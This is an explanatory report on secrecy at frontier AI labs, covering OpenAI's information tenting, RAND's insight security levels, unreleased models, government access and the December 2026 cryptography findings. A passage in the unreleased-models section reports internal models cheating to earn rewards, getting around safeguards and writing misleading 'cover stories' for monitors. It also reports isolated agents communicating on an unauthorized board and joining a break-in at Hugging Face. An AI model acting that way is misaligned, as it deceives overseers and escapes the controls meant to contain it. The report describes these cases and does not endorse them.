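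Evaluators can show the public how a company words its own findings. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate, but it suggested a smaller speed-up than the private report did. Readers know this only because METR could read both versions and publish the comparison.

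OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four evaluators, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Delay, selection and silence

A company can hold research back by publishing it late, publishing only on some subjects, or publishing nothing. The evidence is strongest for selective publication, because some of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has said that it withholds capabilities research, and its evaluators must leave out details of model architecture if it asks them to.

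Google's publication delays are well documented. Staff described the rules to two newspapers, two years apart, but nobody outside the company has measured how late the papers are. An outsider could compare a paper's date with the date its technique first appeared in a product, but only if Google disclosed which products used the technique, and it usually keeps that secret.

All of the main labs were still publishing when Strauss and colleagues finished counting in March 2025, but they were silent on particular subjects, above all how they train their best models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has postponed a paper for three years or will never release it.

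A publication delay only adds the length of the embargo to the time a closed state program already needs to absorb published work. When a lab withholds its training methods entirely, the program has to discover them itself or hire someone who already knows them, as OpenAI has to do with whatever Google withholds.

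## Secrecy between colleagues inside the companies

A lab can leave a training method out of its papers, but any employee who uses the method could still take it to a rival. Labs have therefore begun to limit what each employee knows, much as intelligence agencies do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an early version of this secrecy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. He called techniques that make training more efficient "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as extra chips, and said that Anthropic told employees about each one only if they needed to know. Although many employees could then leak one multiplier, very few could leak them all.

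Gains from separate techniques multiply, so dividing knowledge of the techniques among employees limits the damage from a leak. If a lab has ten techniques that each make a chip do the work of 1.3 chips, together they make it do the work of about 14 (1.3¹⁰). An employee who knows only one of them can give a rival a 1.3-fold gain.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much laxer industry in *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the labs to tighten security. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal limits on information, and that staff talked too freely at San Francisco parties. He thought only dozens of people at a lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough. He wanted labs to follow the example of quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models. People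 had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet the firms kept their secrets.

Aschenbrenner was arguing for a crackdown, so he had a reason to describe the labs at their worst, and Amodei had a reason to sound careful. Each may still have been right about the company he knew best. Other testimony supports Aschenbrenner on OpenAI. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

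### Information tenting at OpenAI

The most detailed account of need-to-know rules at a frontier lab is a July 2025 Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI. Several outlets summarized it but added little independent evidence.

OpenAI calls its practice information tenting. Each sensitive project has a "tent", and only staff whom the company has approved, or "read in", may see or discuss the work. OpenAI developed its reasoning model o1 this way in 2024, under the codename Strawberry. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reported that only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in the company's shared spaces. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that the separation between teams also covered code and data.

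OpenAI took other measures too:

- It put fingerprint scanners on some parts of its offices.
- It kept some of its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet.
- It blocked its internal systems from reaching the internet unless someone explicitly approved the connection.
- It vetted staff more strictly and tightened entry to its data centers.

It also hired a security chief from Palantir, a data company that does a lot of military work, and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, to its board.

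The scanners and offline machines mainly protect files, such as model weights. Tenting protects what people know, and of these measures it most resembles the compartmentalization of a state program.

OpenAI gave a general explanation, telling the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security and privacy because it wanted to lead the industry, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that the company also said it was not responding to any specific incident. In a paper on its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI says that its security measures "scale with the capabilities of our models" and that it will keep investing in protection against insider threats.

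People close to OpenAI gave a more specific reason. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the company has been tightening security since 2024 and accelerated the effort after DeepSeek, which OpenAI accused of distilling its models, released R1 in January 2025.

Tenting would have done very little to prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers, and OpenAI sells those to the public. OpenAI had also set up the Strawberry tent months before R1 appeared. DeepSeek's success may have convinced OpenAI that rivals would try hard to copy it, but tenting is better suited to stopping spies and employees who talk too much.

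Some staff found the rules hard to work under. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". Because access covered a whole project, an engineer who needed one setting from o1's training would have had to join the entire project or do without. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to the particular information they needed.

Dividing secrets more finely requires more decisions about access. If a company of 1,000 people has one secret project, it has to make up to 1,000 decisions about who may join. If it splits the project into 20 parts, it may have to make 20,000, and whoever decides has to understand both the secret and the work of the person asking for access.

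### The arrest of an OpenAI engineer

OpenAI's measures did not stop someone from hiding a recorder in a conference room where its executives discussed research and strategy. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, and prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

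Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that an OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for hidden devices found a recorder on September 30, plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. According to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere showed the accused engineer, who was not authorized to use the room, near it about half a dozen times in September.

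On October 5, after OpenAI had removed the recorder, the engineer allegedly went back into the room and looked behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI was working with the FBI, and a newly installed camera recorded the visit, so OpenAI may also have allowed it as part of the investigation. Forlini doesn't say when OpenAI restricted the engineer's access.

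ABC News reports only one lasting change to OpenAI's security, the camera. The case is therefore better evidence of the protections OpenAI had before the arrest than of any new rules. OpenAI had specialists looking for listening devices, which is unusual for a technology company, but its control of an important room was weak.

### What makes a technique hard to keep secret

Companies have had little public guidance on protecting what their researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would probably have to do to protect an algorithmic insight from attackers of different strengths. The report, written for RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long advised the US government, leaves each company to decide which insights are worth the effort.

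The RAND team based its advice largely on the judgment of 20 experts who took part in a May 2025 workshop, ten meeting in San Francisco and ten contributing separately. Participants rated how feasible various ways of stealing an insight were for different attackers and how well various defenses would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find defenses that looked too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts at greater length and asked participants and people at the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, to comment on a draft.

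The experts knew much more about security than about AI research. RAND lists four participants with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in espionage using human sources, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. Their ratings are useful evidence about how secrets escape but much weaker evidence about how restrictions affect experiments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect.

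| Property | Easier to protect | Harder to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that someone can explain in a few sentences |
| Access | One small team uses it | Engineers across the company need it |
| Medium and location | It sits in a few controlled places | It is spread across code, slides, messages and people's memories |
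| Observability | It leaves no visible trace in the finished model | Outsiders can infer it from the product |

How much a rival would want the insight also depends on how easily it transfers to other models and how long it stays valuable.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism in Google's transformer is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, and its formula fits on one line. Workshop participants thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. But they could apply it to every later model, whereas stealing weights would give them only one.

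### RAND's five levels

RAND's framework has five insight security levels. Each level includes everything below it and aims to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Main restrictions it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard computer security |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it, and staff get security training |
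| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders acting alone | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives for AI research, software that flags unusual behavior, spot checks |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Two people approve access to the most sensitive insights, and the company reviews travel, relationships, publications and social media |
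| 5 | The strongest states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Vetted or cleared staff only, no remote work, no discussion outside secure areas, possibly housing on site |

An insider has far less money than a criminal group but already has access. RAND groups the two because defending against them takes similar effort. Even at security level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

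Compartments first appear at level 2 and become stricter at each higher level. RAND illustrates this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen, a data researcher, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training text.

1. At level 1, she opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe.
2. At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head sends her a summary of the part she needs.
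3. At level 3, the training team's compartment has a codeword. A member of the team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Software notices that these two compartments have never exchanged anything before, and alerts the security staff.
4. At level 4, two people have to approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.
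5. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on training. Her request goes through an office whose staff can't see technical material. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and people carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

At level 1, an attacker who takes over any employee's account can read the recipe, but from level 2 upward, one who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets only the summary.

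Her summary may also be the wrong one, though, and if she thinks of a second question, she has to start again. At level 1 she could ask ten follow-up questions in an afternoon. At level 5, if each exchange took a week, ten questions would take more than two months, so she would probably ask fewer and guess the other answers.

### Where the companies stand

RAND did not grade any company. The placements below are inferences from secondhand reports, made by matching each known measure to the closest one on RAND's lists.

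| Company and measure | Closest RAND level | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits who knows each compute multiplier (2023) | 2 | Amodei described need-to-know sharing, with no details of how Anthropic enforces it |
| OpenAI approves staff for each tent | 2 or 3 | Approval lists begin at level 2, but walls around code and data suggest the technical enforcement of level 3 |
| OpenAI vets staff more strictly | 3 | RAND adds screening of new hires at this level |
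| OpenAI uses fingerprint scanners | 4 | RAND adds biometric entry to high-risk areas |
| OpenAI keeps some technology on offline computers | 4 | RAND adds offline networks for work with sensitive insights |
| Google DeepMind vets research papers before publication | 4 | RAND adds reviews of outside communications |

The levels are cumulative, so a company with a few level 4 measures has not reached level 4. At level 4, RAND would move talk about extremely sensitive insights into soundproof rooms, but OpenAI let cleared staff discuss o1 in shared spaces. OpenAI's control of its conference room also looks weak for level 3, which is supposed to stop a malicious insider. OpenAI probably stood between levels 2 and 3, with some stronger protections for particular projects. It may have tightened its rules since.

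The industry's formal security standards have mostly concerned weights. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard, which aims to make its most capable models' weights hard to steal. The measures include requiring two people to authorize access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its secure systems. The data limit makes copying weights slow because the files are enormous, but it doesn't stop someone from describing a technique in a short email.

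Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework also defined security levels for model weights, from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner thought DeepMind might have the best security of any lab because it could rely on Google's systems, but he wrote that DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. These levels use a different scale from RAND's and don't measure how freely DeepMind's researchers could talk to one another.

### The top level and a classified facility

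Under RAND's level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require buildings to meet the standard US intelligence agencies use for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room or building for handling the most sensitive intelligence.

| | RAND level 5 | US work on compartmented intelligence | OpenAI, as reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may work there | Staff with clearances or equivalent vetting | Staff with clearances and a need to know | Staff whom OpenAI has vetted and read in |
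| Where they work | Approved secure sites only | A SCIF | Company offices, some with fingerprint entry |
| Where they may discuss the work | Inside secure areas | Inside a SCIF, with cleared colleagues | Shared spaces, with cleared colleagues |
| How many compartments one person may join | One, or a closely related set, for the most sensitive work | Several, if the job requires it | Several, as needed |

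Americans with high-level clearances already follow many of RAND's level 4 rules, such as reporting foreign travel and close foreign contacts and submitting writing about their work for review. Level 5 goes beyond an ordinary classified job. Staff might have to live on or next to the site and wait before moving between compartments. Level 5 is also stricter about conversation than wartime Los Alamos, which held a weekly colloquium.

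The Decoder writes that DeepSeek reportedly makes employees hand in their passports and doesn't let them travel freely outside China. If so, its travel rule is at least as strict as the one in RAND's top security level, but that is little evidence of how strict the rest of its security is.

Clearances would probably be the hardest part for an American company, because the labs rely heavily on foreign researchers, including some of the engineers who built Anthropic's Mythos. RAND gives the example of admitting only cleared people from one country and not routinely sharing insights with foreign staff. City AM reports that many of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent, and that the push for security has come with growing concern about xenophobia.

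A company also can't classify its own work, so it has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could probably learn to resist ordinary economic espionage but would need government help to withstand an all-out Chinese effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say, more cautiously, that some measures at levels 4 and 5 might require government support, and that facilities and vetting could take years to set up.

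### How much compartments slow research

Nearly all the evidence on secrecy between colleagues is testimony or expert opinion. Other outlets' reports that tenting frustrated teams and slowed collaboration trace back to the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. People annoyed by the rules have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who barely noticed them, so these accounts may exaggerate the harm. They may also miss some of it, because staff who never learned about a useful result on another team would not know to complain.

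RAND's experts strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalizing them and that insiders are a main risk. They also largely agreed on what belongs in security levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about protections such as soundproofing and secure rooms. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or too expensive.

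The experts also argued about security measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, mainly over whether the protection was worth the harm. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would cause this harm, and those who stressed the harm generally accepted the need for security. This agreement about the harm is informative because people who favor a measure have a reason to play down its drawbacks, but the panel did not quantify the harm and included only one AI researcher.

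Aschenbrenner's figure of a 10% slowdown was hypothetical. He argued that a lab would avoid such a slowdown for fear of losing to its competitors, even if the United States would benefit from every lab accepting it.

By RAND's figures, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so a chip could do roughly three times as much useful work each year. If compartments slow this progress by a fraction *s*, a year's gain falls from a factor of 3 to 3¹⁻ˢ, and after a year the slower lab needs 3ˢ times as much compute to match an unrestricted one.

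| Slowdown | Efficiency gain after a year | Extra compute needed to catch up | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 times | None | None |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 12% | 5 weeks |
| 30% | 2.2 times | 39% | 16 weeks |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 73% | 26 weeks |

A rich company or government could make up for a 10% slowdown by buying extra chips. A 50% slowdown would be very hard to make up, and it would put the lab a year behind after two years. Aschenbrenner's case for accepting a slowdown is strong if the slowdown is small and much weaker if it is large, and nobody has shown how large it is at a real lab. He also assumed that a lab without internal secrecy rules would lose all its secrets immediately. The more slowly secrets leak, the less a lab gains by slowing itself down to protect them.

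OpenAI built o1 inside a tent and still released it four months before DeepSeek's R1, which puts a loose limit on how much tenting could have slowed the work. OpenAI might have finished sooner without the tent, and its money, chips and staff could have hidden a large loss of speed. Nobody can rerun the project without the tent to measure the delay, and Szilard's estimate for the Manhattan Project has the same problem.

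How much this secrecy hampers research probably depends on which teams a company keeps apart. A team that makes models cheaper to run may rarely need to know how another team chooses training data, but people who design a whole training run need to know about both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the level 5 rule against working in several compartments particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often have to combine insights from different areas.

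The labs' own AI tools make these boundaries harder to keep. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase might reveal one team's methods to another. RAND's report describes this as a growing concern among security staff at frontier labs. The engineer arrested at OpenAI had allegedly asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. A company can restrict each assistant to information its user is allowed to see, but then the assistant can't tell the user that another team has already solved their problem.

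## Unreleased models and what governments are told

The staff of a frontier lab may know little about one another's projects, but many can use models that nobody outside the company has. An unreleased model is one that its developer uses or tests internally but has not made available to the public. In 2026 the US government influenced which models companies released, and it learned of a major discovery made with unreleased models months before the public did.

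### Early warnings about a hidden frontier

In an August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Delaney called the unreleased models inside AI labs a "hidden frontier". Delaney wrote that staff spend months testing and refining every model behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before its release. Delaney approved of the testing but expected companies to also delay releases for commercial reasons, because a model that can do the work of a software engineer or a researcher may be worth more to a company if its rivals can't buy it. Google already encouraged its engineers to use a coding assistant that it had trained on internal data and did not sell. Delaney thought some of the most important systems might never reach the public.

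That October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Charlotte Stix, who works on AI policy, brought the same worry to a wider audience. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) called the companies' private development of AI a serious threat to society. Bengio (2025) summarized their remedy as transparency and effective public oversight.

Companies rarely publish when a model finished training, so it is hard to measure how far the public lags behind the labs. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released about seven months later, on March 14, 2023.

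A release delay of a given length hides more progress when models are improving quickly. Delaney cites estimates by METR that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours, and that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, a company's staff who get a model *d* months before the public can give it tasks about 2 to the power of *d*/7 times as long as publicly available models can handle.

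| Delay before release | Task length inside the company, compared with outside | If the public's best model manages 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 2.4 hours |
| 7 months | 2 times | 4 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.6 hours |

These figures are rough. They assume that models improve as fast inside the companies as METR's measurements imply, and a company may improve a model while testing it, so that the public gets a better version than staff first used. But if the doubling time halved, a seven-month delay would hide a fourfold difference.

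Delaney also saw a benefit in the delay. During this "adaptation buffer", security firms could use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything as good.

### Release restrictions in 2026

Anthropic came close to this idea with Mythos. The company let selected users, including the NSA, try the model but did not offer it to the public. The public at least knew that Mythos existed and roughly why it was unavailable.

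In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Export controls limit what a company may share with foreigners. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, which would explain why the controls applied to some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic may have cut off Americans too because a company that sells a model over the internet can't easily check each customer's citizenship.

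For a while, a government order kept one of the best American models from everyone, including people the order was not aimed at. Axios noted that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked second only to Fable in one comparison of web development skills, which made it the best model available for that work.

The Philadelphia Inquirer described the ban on foreign citizens as brief, and on November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the general public. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5.2, to cybersecurity and biomedical organizations that apply for it. Most customers therefore have Anthropic's best released model with some of its abilities blocked.

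Axios suggested that the June controls might make the leading American companies wary of showing off their most capable models. A company that announced a powerful model might prompt another order, while one that said nothing could keep using the model internally. But companies also need to impress customers, investors and recruits, and Anthropic kept releasing new models after June.

American companies may not be the only ones with strong unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good".

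In 2026 the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. OpenAI itself chose to stagger the release of GPT-2 in 2019, and it publicly explained its reasons at each stage. When a government asks privately, customers may not know why they have to wait.

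OpenAI's case may not be unusual. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He compares the practice to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name the models, and he says it is unclear why officials keep the practice quiet. If he is right, the government may have partly caused some delays that outsiders attributed to a company's caution.

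### Staff who doubt that the best models can be released

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that by late 2026 many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some were arguing about whether to release them at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

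Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. The first is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. More capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, which sometimes includes getting around safeguards.

The other reason is that the written reasoning companies read to catch bad behavior may be unreliable. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes do not write out their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers in 2024, it argued that unfiltered reasoning would help it monitor the model. That argument is much weaker if the reasoning a model writes does not reliably show what it is doing.

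Outsiders have seen some of what unreleased models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Unreleased models also carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

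These cases give an uneven picture, because a company chooses which mathematical results to announce but can't easily hide a break-in at another company. Outsiders can't tell from either kind of event how much better the internal models are at ordinary tasks.

Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. A middle course would be to keep the strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit from them through products for particular fields, such as business, science and mathematics.

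An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work.

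Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but Mills doesn't report how many of them work at the companies or what share of their colleagues agree. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to contact a reporter. Still, neither company disputed in its published reply that it had much stronger models in-house.

Outsiders can also find out less about a model that a company keeps internal. Customers can't test it for faults, and California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new frontier model only when it releases the model.

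### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve. Anyone who found a good enough shortcut could read protected messages or forge digital signatures. A large quantum computer, if somebody builds one, could solve some of these problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics. Organizations have been adopting them slowly.

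On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses that the two companies had found in the older methods.

| Subject | What the companies announced | What they did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery | Each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet | Which algorithms have the weaknesses |
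| How they made it | Their researchers were testing unreleased models | The methods and the names of the models |
| When | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
| The danger | No immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards | How much computing power an attack would need |
| Their response | Both will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and both are adding safeguards to their models | Whether they had paused the research |

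The companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei writes that the private talks with the NSA, which also involved Google, took place in the summer, and that the companies also briefed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

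The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption itself. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

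On December 6, Reuters published the fullest account of the pause, citing two unnamed people (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, one of them said, and Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause.

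The public first heard about the findings from the government on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the companies or the algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call to move faster, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

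A calm assessment and an urgent instruction can both be reasonable here, because an attack that nobody can yet carry out may become practical, and large organizations need years to replace their encryption.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, confirmed the finding a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it concerned algorithms now in use and was unrelated to research that Anthropic had published three days earlier, which described a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. He expected that only governments could exploit the discovery, and he saw no immediate threat. He would not name the algorithms, and he said that questions about who had made the discovery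 and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

His confirmation is useful because the British agency can judge such a result and did not make the discovery. It is stronger evidence that the finding is valid than that it is new. GCHQ kept its own invention of public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, so a British official might not know, or might not disclose, that GCHQ's codebreakers had already known of a weakness. Whitehouse also said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, which means an allied government was handling a commercial discovery as a secret.

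In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the independent cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) criticized how little the public had been told. He wrote that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had posted one short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. As he understood it, the cryptographers who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Others guessed at the details. He worried that frightened organizations would rush to replace their encryption, which would cost more and cause more breakdowns than a planned move.

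Soghoian also asked whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the public about security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A similar suspicion arose in 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and had exploited it. The NSA denied this.

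### The NSA's proposed rules

The NSA may now want something more lasting than a pause. Reuters reported that the agency had sent AI companies proposed rules on cryptography research:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result achieved with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

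Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s it tried to control the use and export of strong encryption software and eventually failed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government had such a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". He was talking about code-breaking, not AI research in general.

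In a less accommodating joint statement, the companies agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and pointed out that labs also exist outside the United States. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do whatever research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

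One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese researchers are working on the same problem, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Both sources may dislike the pause and have reason to stress the delay. But Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately within the same few months, which suggests that another lab with comparable models could find them too.

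The officials' worry about theft, by contrast, is a reason for the pause. A company that stops looking for attacks has fewer for others to steal, and the pause gives banks, governments and websites time to change their encryption. The pause makes most sense if it is short and the companies' security is weak. It becomes less useful as rivals' own models improve, however well the companies protect theirs.

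The clearance rule would also divide the companies' staff. The companies employ foreign experts all over the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to Americans. One of the sources said the government might classify the research of some foreign cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

### How governments learn what companies know

The companies chose to tell the NSA about the cryptographic weaknesses. Governments have other ways to learn about a model, some voluntary and some required by law.

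| Channel | Example | What the government gets | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart | The model's behavior, sometimes without safeguards | Yes |
| Contracts for classified networks | Special versions of Claude for US security agencies | The model's behavior, with the weights on machines inside the network | Yes, at the cost of the contract |
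| Incident and risk reports | California's SB 53 | Facts about serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | No, if the law covers the model |
| Technical documents for regulators | The EU's AI Act | Architecture, size and training compute | No, for models on the EU market |
| Private briefings and requests | The cryptography findings | Whatever the company decides to share | Yes, in principle |

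In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Government testers give a model questions and tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and score the results. The company normally keeps the weights on its own servers. Testers sometimes see more than customers do. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given American and British testers versions of its models with no safeguards, along with documents on how the safeguards worked. Those documents would help someone protect a model or attack its protections, but would help little in training one.

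Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading labs had not given Britain's institute access to their new models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November.

Tests done just before release also miss any model that a company never plans to release. Delaney therefore wanted CAISI to test models earlier in development, and wanted companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems and how they used and protected them. VandeHei's account suggests that the NSA has since begun to do some of this. He considers it the only federal agency with both the skill and the staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities.

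Contracts give governments closer access to the models. A classified network has no connection to a company's public servers, so a copy of the weights has to run on approved machines inside it. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at the Los Alamos laboratory. That June Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security agencies. These versions are less likely to refuse to work with classified material, so they may suit an agency better than the public ones without being more capable.

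When a model's weights are on a government machine, a contract can still forbid the agency to copy or examine them, and a cloud company may run the machine and show the agency only the model's answers. Even an agency that could study the weights freely would learn the model's size and design, but not how the company chose its data or recovered from failed training runs.

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disputed how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted fewer limits on a model it already had, and removing those limits would not have taught it how to build such a model.

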